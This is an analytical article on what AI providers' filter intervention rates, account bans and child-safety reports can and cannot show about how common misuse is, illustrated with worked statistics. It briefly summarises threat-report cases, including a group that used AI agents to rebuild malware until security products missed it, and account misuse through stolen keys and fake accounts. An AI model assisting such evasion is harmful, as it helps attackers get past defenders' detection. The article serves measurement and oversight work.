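# What filter intervention rates can and cannot tell us about the prevalence of AI misuse

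## How AI misuse filters work and what companies report about them

Companies that run AI models as a service forbid uses such as writing malware, defrauding people or producing sexual images of children. They use automated systems and staff to stop customers who try anyway, and several publish how often they intervene. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for July to December 2025 in the January edition of the same web page.

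Misuse of Claude may have risen a good deal in six months, but the eightfold rise in bans cannot by itself show how much. Anthropic bans accounts for harmful use, but also for breaking its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported countries. Its business also grew very fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about twelve times the figure of a year earlier. The bans themselves also seem to have changed, since more of the same misuse, handled in the same way, would not obviously lead to more successful appeals. Appeals ran at about 3.5 per hundred bans in both half-years, but Anthropic reversed its decision in roughly 11 percent of them in early 2026, up from 3 percent in late 2025.

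Misuse means use of an AI system for a purpose its provider prohibits because it could harm others. The provider is the company that runs the model as a service and can monitor its use. Under this definition, someone who signs up from an unsupported country and asks for cooking tips is not misusing the system, but can still be among the 11.4 million. A filter is an automated system, usually a classifier, that screens requests or answers and can block, reroute or flag them. An intervention is any action that a filter or an enforcement team takes, whether a block, a switch to a weaker model, a warning, a ban or a report to the authorities.

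### The layers of safeguards

The model itself is the earliest safeguard. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles and on human feedback so that it declines harmful requests, even when a user presents them as role-play; Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) outlines this training. A refusal happens inside one conversation, and the company may never learn of it. It is not an intervention as defined above, because no filter or enforcement team acted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a count of refusals on its transparency page, so a refused request for a phishing email may not appear in any published number.

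Classifiers are models that run alongside the conversation and score how strongly a piece of text or an image resembles some banned category. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models and can run several at once, each assigned to one type of harm. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described a similar arrangement, in which a specially trained version of its moderation model screened shared ChatGPT conversations and "GPTs", the customised chatbots that users can publish. A real-time classifier works mainly from the current exchange, so it produces a count of flagged or blocked requests, or of sessions with at least one flag. For uploaded images, both companies add hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known child sexual abuse images and so finds only images that somebody has already catalogued.

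Some misuse becomes visible only over days or weeks, so providers have to review an account's past activity to find it. OpenAI had an automated system that kept each account's history of violations, sent warnings and could cut off a service or close the account after repeated misuse. Human reviewers typically made the individual findings that could lead to a closure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators follow up leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Reviewers have far more context than a classifier, but they work slowly and look only where something has prompted them to, so their case counts are small. Anthropic based an analysis of cyberattacks on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a period in which it banned at least a million accounts for all reasons.

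Any of this can lead to a ban. Ban figures count accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many people were behind those accounts or how much harm each person attempted.

US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which detects known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet catalogued, and 193 concerned other things such as grooming or trafficking. (The three categories fall 254 short of the total, and Anthropic does not explain the gap.) The split between known and new images reflects how much easier known images are to find as well as what people uploaded, so it does not show that known images outnumber new ones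 by six to one among Claude's users.

Providers also publish threat reports, which are collections of case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from influence campaigns to biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. Investigators found more than 20 target organisations. In another, criminals stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so their misuse ran under the victim's name. These details are useful for defending networks, but the report's figures are counts of victims and stolen records. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and states that they "aren't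 typical misuse".

### The basic measurements

The terms for judging a filter come from medical testing and are easiest to follow with whole numbers. In a hypothetical example, suppose a provider handles 1,000 sessions in a day, and someone who read them all and knew every user's purpose would find 20 cases of misuse.

| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter intervened | 16 | 24 | 40 |
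| Filter did not intervene | 4 | 956 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of sessions that are misuse, whether or not anyone detected it. In the table, it is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. The intervention rate is interventions divided by all sessions, 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent. Sensitivity is the share of misuse sessions in which the filter intervenes, 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions in which it intervenes, 24 out of 980, or about 2.4 percent. Precision is the share of interventions that fall on real misuse, 16 out of 40, or 40 percent. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of interventions that fall on legitimate sessions, which here is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent.

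All of these depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter intervenes. If the provider lowers the threshold, the filter catches more of the 20 misuse sessions and also stops more of the other 980, but the number of misuse sessions doesn't change.

The provider sees only the right-hand column of this table, which shows 40 interventions and 960 sessions that went through. It can roughly estimate how the 40 divide into 16 and 24 by reviewing them or waiting for appeals. To learn about the 4, it would have to search the 960 sessions its filter let through.

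### What companies publish, and under what duty

Much of the public record is voluntary. Anthropic's page lists bans, appeals, successful appeals and child-safety reports every six months. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, but not the number of banned accounts. The two companies' misuse figures therefore overlap only on child safety. Even there, comparing OpenAI's total with Anthropic's 15,079 tells us little, because the companies differ in how many people use their products, what those people can upload or generate, and how much effort each puts into detecting misuse.

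The main legal duty to report comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law. It requires online intermediaries to report on their content moderation once a year, or twice a year for the largest platforms and search engines. The reports must cover account terminations and the accuracy of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has required companies to collect the data in a common format since July 2025, with the first reports in that format due in early 2026.

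Lawmakers wrote the EU's Digital Services Act with social networks and marketplaces in mind, and its reporting forms fit chatbots badly. Anthropic reports only on the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers, and remarks that the format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". OpenAI's return for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, a developer forum and the first Sora video generator, for EU users only. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can produce several actions, each counted separately. It also explains that the company records warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures include people it only warned.

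The law requires more reporting on errors than any of the voluntary pages provide. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) includes a table for the use of automated tools and "indicators of accuracy". Large platforms fill it with accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity), broken down by service and language. With reliable values for precision and recall, an outsider could work back from the 40 interventions in the example to the 20 cases of misuse.

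AI companies' written accounts fall well short of that. For 2024, under a heading about accuracy and the possible rate of error, OpenAI described how it trains and checks its human reviewers and gave one number: a new version of its moderation model had done 42 percent better on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precision and sensitivity trade off across all thresholds. This is a reasonable way to compare two models, but it does not give the precision or sensitivity at the threshold OpenAI uses. Because OpenAI did not state the starting point, a 42 percent improvement could describe a good filter or a mediocre one. OpenAI's cover letter for 2025 mentions human oversight and safeguards against mistaken outcomes but gives no error rate, and neither does Anthropic's overview. Both companies leave the template entries to separate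 spreadsheets. To interpret any recall figure there, readers would also need to know how the company found the misuse that its filter missed.

OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) are about to increase because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes this as placing ChatGPT under the law's strictest tier. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has four months from the designation to comply with the extra obligations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. Anthropic reports that its EU audience was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

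The best survey of whether developers publish enforcement statistics is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure, one of which is whether the developer publishes statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy, the document that lists forbidden uses. That point is one of five about such policies, and only Anthropic earned all five. Meta earned only the two that every developer earned, for stating who may use the model and for what, so it had no qualifying enforcement statistics. The other eleven each missed one or two of the remaining three points, so we can't tell from the group scores which of them earned the point for enforcement statistics.

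The average score across all 100 points was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. The fall in scores is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it appears, because part of it comes from the researchers replacing more than half of the indicators and making several others stricter. Ban counts can also change because of changes in how they are measured.

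### From interventions to misuse

Someone who treats these figures as a measure of misuse is reasoning more or less like this:

1. Over some period, the filter intervened in *x* percent of uses.
2. Interventions track misuse.
3. So about *x* percent of uses were misuse.

There is also a trend version, which lies behind the question about Anthropic's eightfold rise:

1. Interventions rose by a factor of *k* from one period to the next.
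2. The relation between interventions and misuse stayed the same.
3. So misuse rose by a factor of about *k*.

A rate needs a denominator, but Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Outsiders can see a count of 11.4 million bans, for example, but not the total number of accounts. One of the few published percentages comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, in which the company has a duty to investors. EconoTimes reports that, according to the filing, customers whom Anthropic had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Because this is a share of revenue, it doesn't show how much of Claude's use is misuse. It also includes commercial breaches that may harm only Anthropic, appears to include what those customers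 spent on permitted work, and leaves out violators Anthropic failed to identify.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In the invented example, the intervention rate is 4 percent and prevalence is 2 percent, so a reader who equated them would overstate misuse by a factor of two. With a filter that is less sensitive or intervenes less readily, the same reader could easily understate it. The two figures are equal only if the filter happens to stop as many legitimate sessions as it lets harmful ones through.

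People who would never take an intervention rate at face value as a measure of misuse often accept a change in that rate as a measure of how misuse has changed. This seems safer because the filter can be inaccurate as long as its error rates are the same in both periods. That is still a strong assumption, since companies retune these systems constantly. Even if it holds, interventions may not rise in proportion to misuse. If misuse in the example doubles from 20 sessions to 40, with the total still at 1,000 and both error rates unchanged, interventions rise from 40 to about 56, or roughly 40 percent, because most of the sessions the filter stops are legitimate and legitimate use has not grown. When a company publishes a raw count, the comparison also requires total use to hold steady, and Anthropic's clearly did not in 2026.

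Criminologists have argued since the nineteenth century about the same inference, from recorded cases to actual ones. Police statistics include only the offences that somebody reported or an officer noticed, and that the police then recorded. Criminologists call the rest the dark figure. A rise in recorded domestic violence can mean that there is more violence, that more victims are willing to call, or that officers have begun to record incidents they used to settle informally. Detected fraud is even harder to interpret, because the victim of a competent fraud may never know of it, and a benefits agency that hires more investigators will usually find more fraud even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed. Criminologists and fraud researchers have developed ways to estimate what enforcement misses, including victim surveys and audits of randomly chosen cases. An AI provider has an advantage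 over a police force because, for as long as it keeps its logs, it has a record of the sessions its filter let through and could draw a sample from them.

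## What is being counted

A provider sampling its logs would first have to decide whether to draw single requests, whole sessions, accounts, or the people behind the accounts. None of these choices is neutral, and each gives a different prevalence.

### One month, four prevalences

In a hypothetical month, a small provider handles 1,000,000 requests in 100,000 sessions, from 10,000 accounts belonging to 8,000 people. Someone who knew every user's purpose would trace all the misuse to 40 of these people. Four run an investment fraud through 460 accounts, one writes malware for breaking into company networks, and 35 each ask for a threatening message to send to someone they know.

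| | Requests | Sessions | Accounts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring | 9,000 | 1,900 | 460 | 4 |
| Malware author | 950 | 65 | 5 | 1 |
| Threatening messages | 50 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| All misuse | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 40 |
| All use | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |

All four percentages are correct, so a newspaper could truthfully report that one account in 20 was involved in misuse, or that one person in 200 was. Most readers probably have people in mind when they ask how common misuse is, but the provider sees accounts and has to guess which ones share an owner. The unit also changes which kind of misuse seems most common. Threatening messages account for 35 of the 40 people but only 50 of the 10,000 requests, so the main problem appears to be harassment in the "people" column and fraud in the "requests" column.

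Operations and victims don't fit in the table because they have no obvious denominator. An investigator would call the fraud ring one operation, but nobody counts the legitimate projects needed for the denominator. There can be more victims than offenders, or no victims if the malware never works. The number of files is also a poor guide to the number of victims. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one abused child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material that companies and the public have sent to the clearinghouse.

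In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs* (Kim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to do this. The case therefore adds 3, about 24,000 or more than 16 million to a total, depending on whether Anthropic counts companies, accounts or exchanges. Linking the accounts to the companies also took investigation. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) mentions matching internet addresses, metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

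### Attempts, successes and severity

Suppose the model refuses, or a filter blocks, 6,000 of the month's 10,000 misuse requests. Prevalence by request is still 1 percent, because a request counts as misuse based on its purpose, whatever the answer. Counting only the 4,000 requests that got help would give 0.4 percent. Even that help may not lead to harm, since the malware may not run and the target of the fraud may hang up. The provider can see requests and answers in its logs, but it rarely learns what happened afterwards.

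Published intervention counts mix these stages. A block on real misuse records an attempt that failed, at least for the moment, whereas a ban may come after weeks of answered requests. A total of blocks and bans would therefore combine failed attempts with successful ones, and a provider that got better at blocking misuse early could report more interventions even as its misusers achieved less.

A plain count also gives the malware author the same weight as someone who once asked for a nasty text message. Statistics Canada addresses this problem in police data with its Crime Severity Index, which weights each offence by the sentences courts hand down for it. AI providers have no court sentences to base weights on. Reasonable people could defend a weight of either 100 or 10 for the malware author. If each person in the example who asked for threatening messages counts 1 and each fraudster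 20, the malware author makes up 47 percent of the month's misuse at the higher weight and 8 percent at the lower.

Some organisations publish a separate count of the worst cases. NCMEC, for example, received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

Anthropic's estimate that rule-breaking customers supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue is also weighted, in this case by spending. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. At those averages, 5 to 7 percent of revenue could come from roughly 800 to 1,100 large customers or from 8 to 11 million small ones. The filing does not identify the rule-breaking customers,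 as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) notes. Readers therefore cannot tell from the revenue share whether it reflects hundreds of businesses breaking commercial terms or millions of people trying to commit fraud, which would be very different problems.

### Anthropic's ban series

Anthropic has published ban totals for four half-year periods. Its web page shows the latest total, and archived copies of the page show the earlier totals and Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban at the time.

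| Period | Banned accounts | Change from previous half-year | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | down 37% | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 2.1 times | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 7.9 times | the same three |

The Usage Policy is Anthropic's list of forbidden uses, and of the three grounds it comes closest to misuse. It was the only ground Anthropic gave in February 2025 and again that August. By January 2026 Anthropic had added its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, but it kept the heading "Banned Accounts" and put no note beside the figure to mark the change.

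It's unclear whether the new wording changed what the total includes. Anthropic may have begun to count bans that it had previously left out, in which case the first two figures aren't directly comparable with the last two. Or it may only have described more fully what the total had always included. The wording changed between August 2025 and January 2026, so it could help explain the doubling in late 2025, but it can't explain the eightfold jump, because the stated grounds were the same before and after that jump.

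Bans of Claude accounts fell by more than a third in the first half of 2025. Misuse may have fallen by as much, or Anthropic may have cleared out a large batch of junk accounts in late 2024 and had fewer to ban the next time.

The last jump has at least five possible explanations: more users, accounts created in bulk, stricter regional enforcement, new detection, and more misuse.

Growth appears to explain nearly all of the rise in bans over a year, but less of the rise since the second half of 2025. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, so revenue rose 14-fold in a year, while bans rose 16.5-fold. Quarterly figures from EconoTimes and twelve-month figures from Sacra together imply revenue of about $3.4 billion in the second half of 2025. From then to the first half of 2026, revenue grew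 a little less than fivefold and bans nearly eightfold.

Revenue is also a poor proxy for the number of accounts. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Revenue can grow this way without any new accounts, so the number of paying accounts probably rose much less than revenue. However, free accounts bring in no revenue, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast their number grew.

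Bulk-created accounts could greatly inflate the total. A script can open thousands with little effort, and if Anthropic closes them at sign-up, each one adds a ban without anyone having sent Claude a request. The 24,000 accounts in the case of the three Chinese companies equal only 0.2 percent of the 11.4 million total, but spammers and resellers may well run more than that. People who return after a ban also add to the count. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned investors about such replacement accounts.

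Regional enforcement is a plausible contributor to the total, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and in September 2025 extended its restrictions to companies under majority Chinese ownership. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, presents the 11.4 million bans as proof that Anthropic enforces its rules recklessly and would rather punish ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one. The total doesn't show what the banned users had done, so it supports neither that conclusion nor the conclusion that there is a wave of AI crime.

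Anthropic also began introducing identity checks as an enforcement tool in this period. Its help page, copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, describes them as being introduced "for a few use cases", which suggests a limited effect on the total. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic made a larger expansion to its monitoring in August and September 2026, too late to explain the 11.4 million, but this will affect the next figure.

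More misuse remains possible, but Anthropic's threat reports give no total that anyone could compare with an earlier period.

The published data do little to separate these explanations. Revenue gives a rough idea of growth, and the archived pages rule out the change of wording as a direct cause of the last jump. To tell the other four explanations apart, a reader would need bans broken down by reason, country or account age, and Anthropic publishes none of these breakdowns. Anthropic's EU report doesn't help either, because it ends in December 2025, before the jump. Knowing how many of the banned accounts had ever sent a request would help a good deal.

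The ban count also lacks a usable denominator. Dividing 11.4 million bans by Sacra's figure of 40 million smaller customers gives 28 percent, but a banned account may never have belonged to a paying customer, and one customer can hold several accounts.

### The "Generative AI" reports

The law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a single body collects the reports. Even so, the public can badly misunderstand a CSAM figure when the category is vague, as happened with a much-quoted figure from 2025.

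The reporting form for NCMEC's CyberTipline has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that companies had filed 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 and OpenAI 75,000. The article's headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. NCMEC's blog post was more careful but did not explain what the reports contained.

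In late January 2026, Bloomberg reported that 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, which had used hash matching to scan its AI training data for known abuse images. All of Amazon's reports came from these scans. Amazon stated that none concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78 percent of the total was unrelated to images made by AI. Amazon's reports also did not involve anyone misusing an AI system, since no user had asked a model for anything.

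Many of the files Amazon flagged may not have been child sexual abuse material. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it deliberately set a broad threshold for its scans, which "yields a high percentage of false positives", but it did not give the percentage.

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how the misunderstanding lasted for six months. She and her colleagues had already learned from interviews that companies tick the box for different reasons. One company may mean that a model produced an image, another that a user typed a request for one, and a third that a user uploaded a known image alongside a prompt. Companies can explain in a free-text field, but one that sends over 2,000 reports a day is unlikely to do so for each one. Pfefferkorn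 asked NCMEC to replace the single box with options that state the role AI played.

According to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC quickly replied that it was in the early stages of a project, expected to take several years, to allow more detailed reporting. It pointed out that companies largely decide what to include, so a better form would still depend on what they chose to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the file in question nor its digital fingerprint. NCMEC also said it had only just learned of the false positives. In its statement to Engadget, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would contain too little to act on, and had set up a separate channel to keep them apart from its others. Both accounts can be true, and Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations.

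NCMEC later published a breakdown for the whole of 2025, when the total reached 1.5 million. The category figures below come from its *Generative AI (GAI)*. All are rounded, most of them down, so they don't quite add up to the total.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
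| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

Reports of people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material come to about half a percent of the total. NCMEC's annual report gives a much larger number, more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, which is the sum of the rows for 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. Four-fifths of the 182,000 therefore seem to be cases in which someone gave an AI tool an abuse file and no written instruction. Uploading such a file is serious in itself, but it is weaker evidence that the person wanted a new image.

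Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material goes a little too far on the evidence she had. Companies other than Amazon still filed about 105,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, more than all companies filed in the whole of 2024. Some of that rise may come from better detection, and many of the reports concern uploads of existing images, so the rise neither establishes nor rules out an increase in generated material.

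The checkbox on reports greatly exaggerated the amount of AI-generated material, but companies' labels on individual files missed most of it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000 as such. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated material, which is a minimum because it leaves out children nobody has identified.

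### How police and platforms choose a unit

Police forces have had to write counting rules for this kind of problem, because one violent incident can involve two victims and four offences. In England and Wales the general rule is one crime per victim. For most of the twentieth century the United States used a "hierarchy rule" in its national figures, under which police counted only the most serious offence in an incident. If a robber shot a shopkeeper dead, police counted only the murder.

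Changing the counting rules can make recorded crime rise when it would otherwise have fallen. In April 1998 the Home Office, the interior ministry responsible for England and Wales, added offences such as common assault to the official count and applied the one-crime-per-victim rule more widely. Police recorded about 5.1 million crimes in the following year, a rise of around 12 percent. Under the old rules the total would have been about 4.5 million, slightly fewer than the year before. Statisticians calculated the total under both sets of rules, so the public could tell how much of the change came from the new rules. Anthropic could have done the same in January 2026 by reporting the bans for late 2025 under both the old and new grounds.

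Some changes in counting rules matter less. When the FBI moved to a system that records up to ten offences per incident, it estimated that counting the additional offences would raise recorded theft by about 3 percent and recorded robbery by less than 1 percent, because most incidents involve only one offence. It's unclear which of these cases AI misuse resembles, though someone who uses a chatbot for fraud may well break several rules in an afternoon.

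Counting bans works rather like the hierarchy rule, since an account that has produced both phishing emails and malware adds only one to the total. OpenAI's EU figures can overcount instead, since removing a piece of content and closing the account behind it count as two actions. OpenAI files user complaints under the category the complainant chose, even when its reviewers find a different violation or none.

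Anthropic's child-safety figures also changed units. Anthropic counted "pieces of content" sent to NCMEC through the end of 2025, and "reports" for the first half of 2026. A report can contain several files, and across all companies in 2025, NCMEC received an average of nearly three files per report. A growth rate calculated between the two periods may therefore compare reports with files.

A new legal duty can have the same effect as a new counting rule. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, which they already had to do for abuse images. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158 percent and reports of trafficking by 323 percent. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the law and regards the new trafficking figures as closer to the real volume. On that view, much of the increase consists of cases that companies would not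 have reported before.

Social media platforms can measure prohibited material as a share of content or as a share of views. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts, of which 10 are prohibited, and moderators remove those 10 after a few people have seen them. The prohibited posts make up 1 percent of content but perhaps 0.01 percent of views. Meta and YouTube both publish estimates based on views because they reason that a post nobody sees does little damage. The share of views is a sensible measure of exposure, but it is little help in estimating how many people tried to post prohibited material, and faster removal will lower it even if they try just as often.

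A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, the person who asked for it, so counting views would add nothing. The nearest equivalent is to count only the misuse requests that the system answered, which gives 0.4 percent in the invented month instead of 1 percent. Unlike views, this count doesn't show how many people the content reached, because a phishing email written by a chatbot can go to one person or a million, and the provider can't see it being sent.

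## False positives and missed misuse

A provider that settles on sessions as its unit can count the sessions in which its filter intervened, but the count mixes two groups. One is misuse that the filter caught. As a share of all sessions, it equals prevalence times sensitivity. The other is legitimate use that the filter stopped by mistake, which equals the legitimate share of sessions times the false positive rate. Together they make up the intervention rate:

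intervention rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

When misuse is rare, 1 − prevalence is close to 1, so the second term is roughly the false positive rate, whatever the exact prevalence.

### When most interventions are mistakes

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, and 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, are misuse. Its filter has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It catches 800 of the misuse sessions and intervenes in 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. The provider reports 10,790 interventions, of which only 7.4 percent are correct, even though the filter classifies about 99 percent of all sessions correctly.

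If misuse doubles to 2,000 sessions while the total stays at a million, interventions rise by about 7 percent, to 11,580. Doubling misuse raised interventions by 40 percent in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, where misuse was 20 times as common.

A filter's precision can be much lower on real traffic than in published tests, because test sets usually contain far more misuse. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter for fraud, bullying and other harms on synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. In English, 96 to 100 percent of its flags were correct, depending on the category. Tuzhykov calculates that precision could be as low as 8 to 20 percent if only 1 percent of messages were harmful. In three of the six categories, the filter flagged no harmless English messages, but each category had only a little over 100 of them, so the false positive rate could still be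 as high as 3 percent.

Filters must be even more accurate when violations are rarer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. They note that at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all positives false.

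AI developers sometimes treat the intervention rate as an error rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, cites a refusal rate of 0.38 percent on real customer traffic for the previous system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.38 percent as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which is a fair approximation if nearly all traffic is harmless. An outsider who saw the same figure in a transparency report might well take it for the share of traffic that is misuse.

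### Working back to prevalence

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and the false positive rate can solve the identity for prevalence:

prevalence = (intervention rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. It is also called the adjusted count, which Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, credit to a 2008 paper by Forman.

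The subtraction removes the false alarms, and the division scales up the remainder to account for missed misuse. The divisor is slightly smaller than the sensitivity because the subtraction also takes off a false-alarm allowance for the sessions that really were misuse. In the example, the intervention rate is 1.079%, so the formula gives 0.079% ÷ 79% = 0.1%, the true prevalence.

The formula works here because its inputs are exactly right. The next table uses the same 10,790 interventions but changes what the provider believes about its filter.

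| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.10% |
| 0.9% | 80% | 0.23% |
| 1.1% | 80% | −0.03% |
| 1.0% | 70% | 0.11% |
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.09% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate can more than double the estimated prevalence or make it negative, which is impossible. An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. This is because false alarms make up almost the whole count, and the estimate is calculated from the small number left after subtracting them.

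To measure a false positive rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a provider would have to test the filter on about 38,000 sessions that it knew to be legitimate. Even then, its estimate of misuse could fall anywhere between the impossible negative value and the doubled one.

Dobi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the correction matters once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example it is more than nine-tenths. They also treat an unexpected rise in measured violations as suspect until staff have rechecked the items behind it, because when violations are rare, labelling errors mostly raise the measured rate. Readers of transparency reports could sensibly do the same.

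The correction also becomes unreliable when a filter intervenes in misuse only slightly more often than in legitimate use. The divisor then approaches zero, and the margin of error can grow sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Einwiller and colleagues used AI judges to measure how often language models endorse authoritarian statements, and some of their margins were very wide. For one model, the corrected figure was 52 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 34 to 100. Part of that width comes from uncertainty about the judges' error rates, which a simple percentage of flagged answers would have left out.

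### What a count does establish

A provider can avoid most of this problem by reviewing its interventions to estimate their precision. Multiplying the number of interventions by their precision gives the amount of misuse the filter detected, which is a minimum for the total. In the example, 10,790 times 7.4 percent is 800 sessions. This minimum holds at any sensitivity, because misuse the filter missed can only raise the total.

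Reviewing interventions can also give a much steadier estimate than subtracting an assumed false positive rate. If staff check 1,000 randomly chosen interventions, they will know the precision to within about 1.6 percentage points. If the sensitivity is 80 percent, dividing the floor by it then gives a prevalence between roughly 0.08 and 0.12 percent.

However, the reviewers have to be good at judging purpose. Suppose they recognise all 800 real cases but also mistake 5 percent of the harmless interventions for misuse. They would add about 500 harmless sessions to the count and report a "floor" of 1,300, when only 1,000 misuse sessions took place. The same error rate inflates the count more when real cases make up a smaller share of the interventions.

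Hash matching comes closer to giving a usable minimum, because a strict match to a known abuse image needs little interpretation. Anthropic's 12,614 hash-matching reports in the first half of 2026 are therefore probably near the true minimum for uploads of known material, counted in reports rather than people. That depends on how strict Anthropic's matching is, as Amazon's many false matches show.

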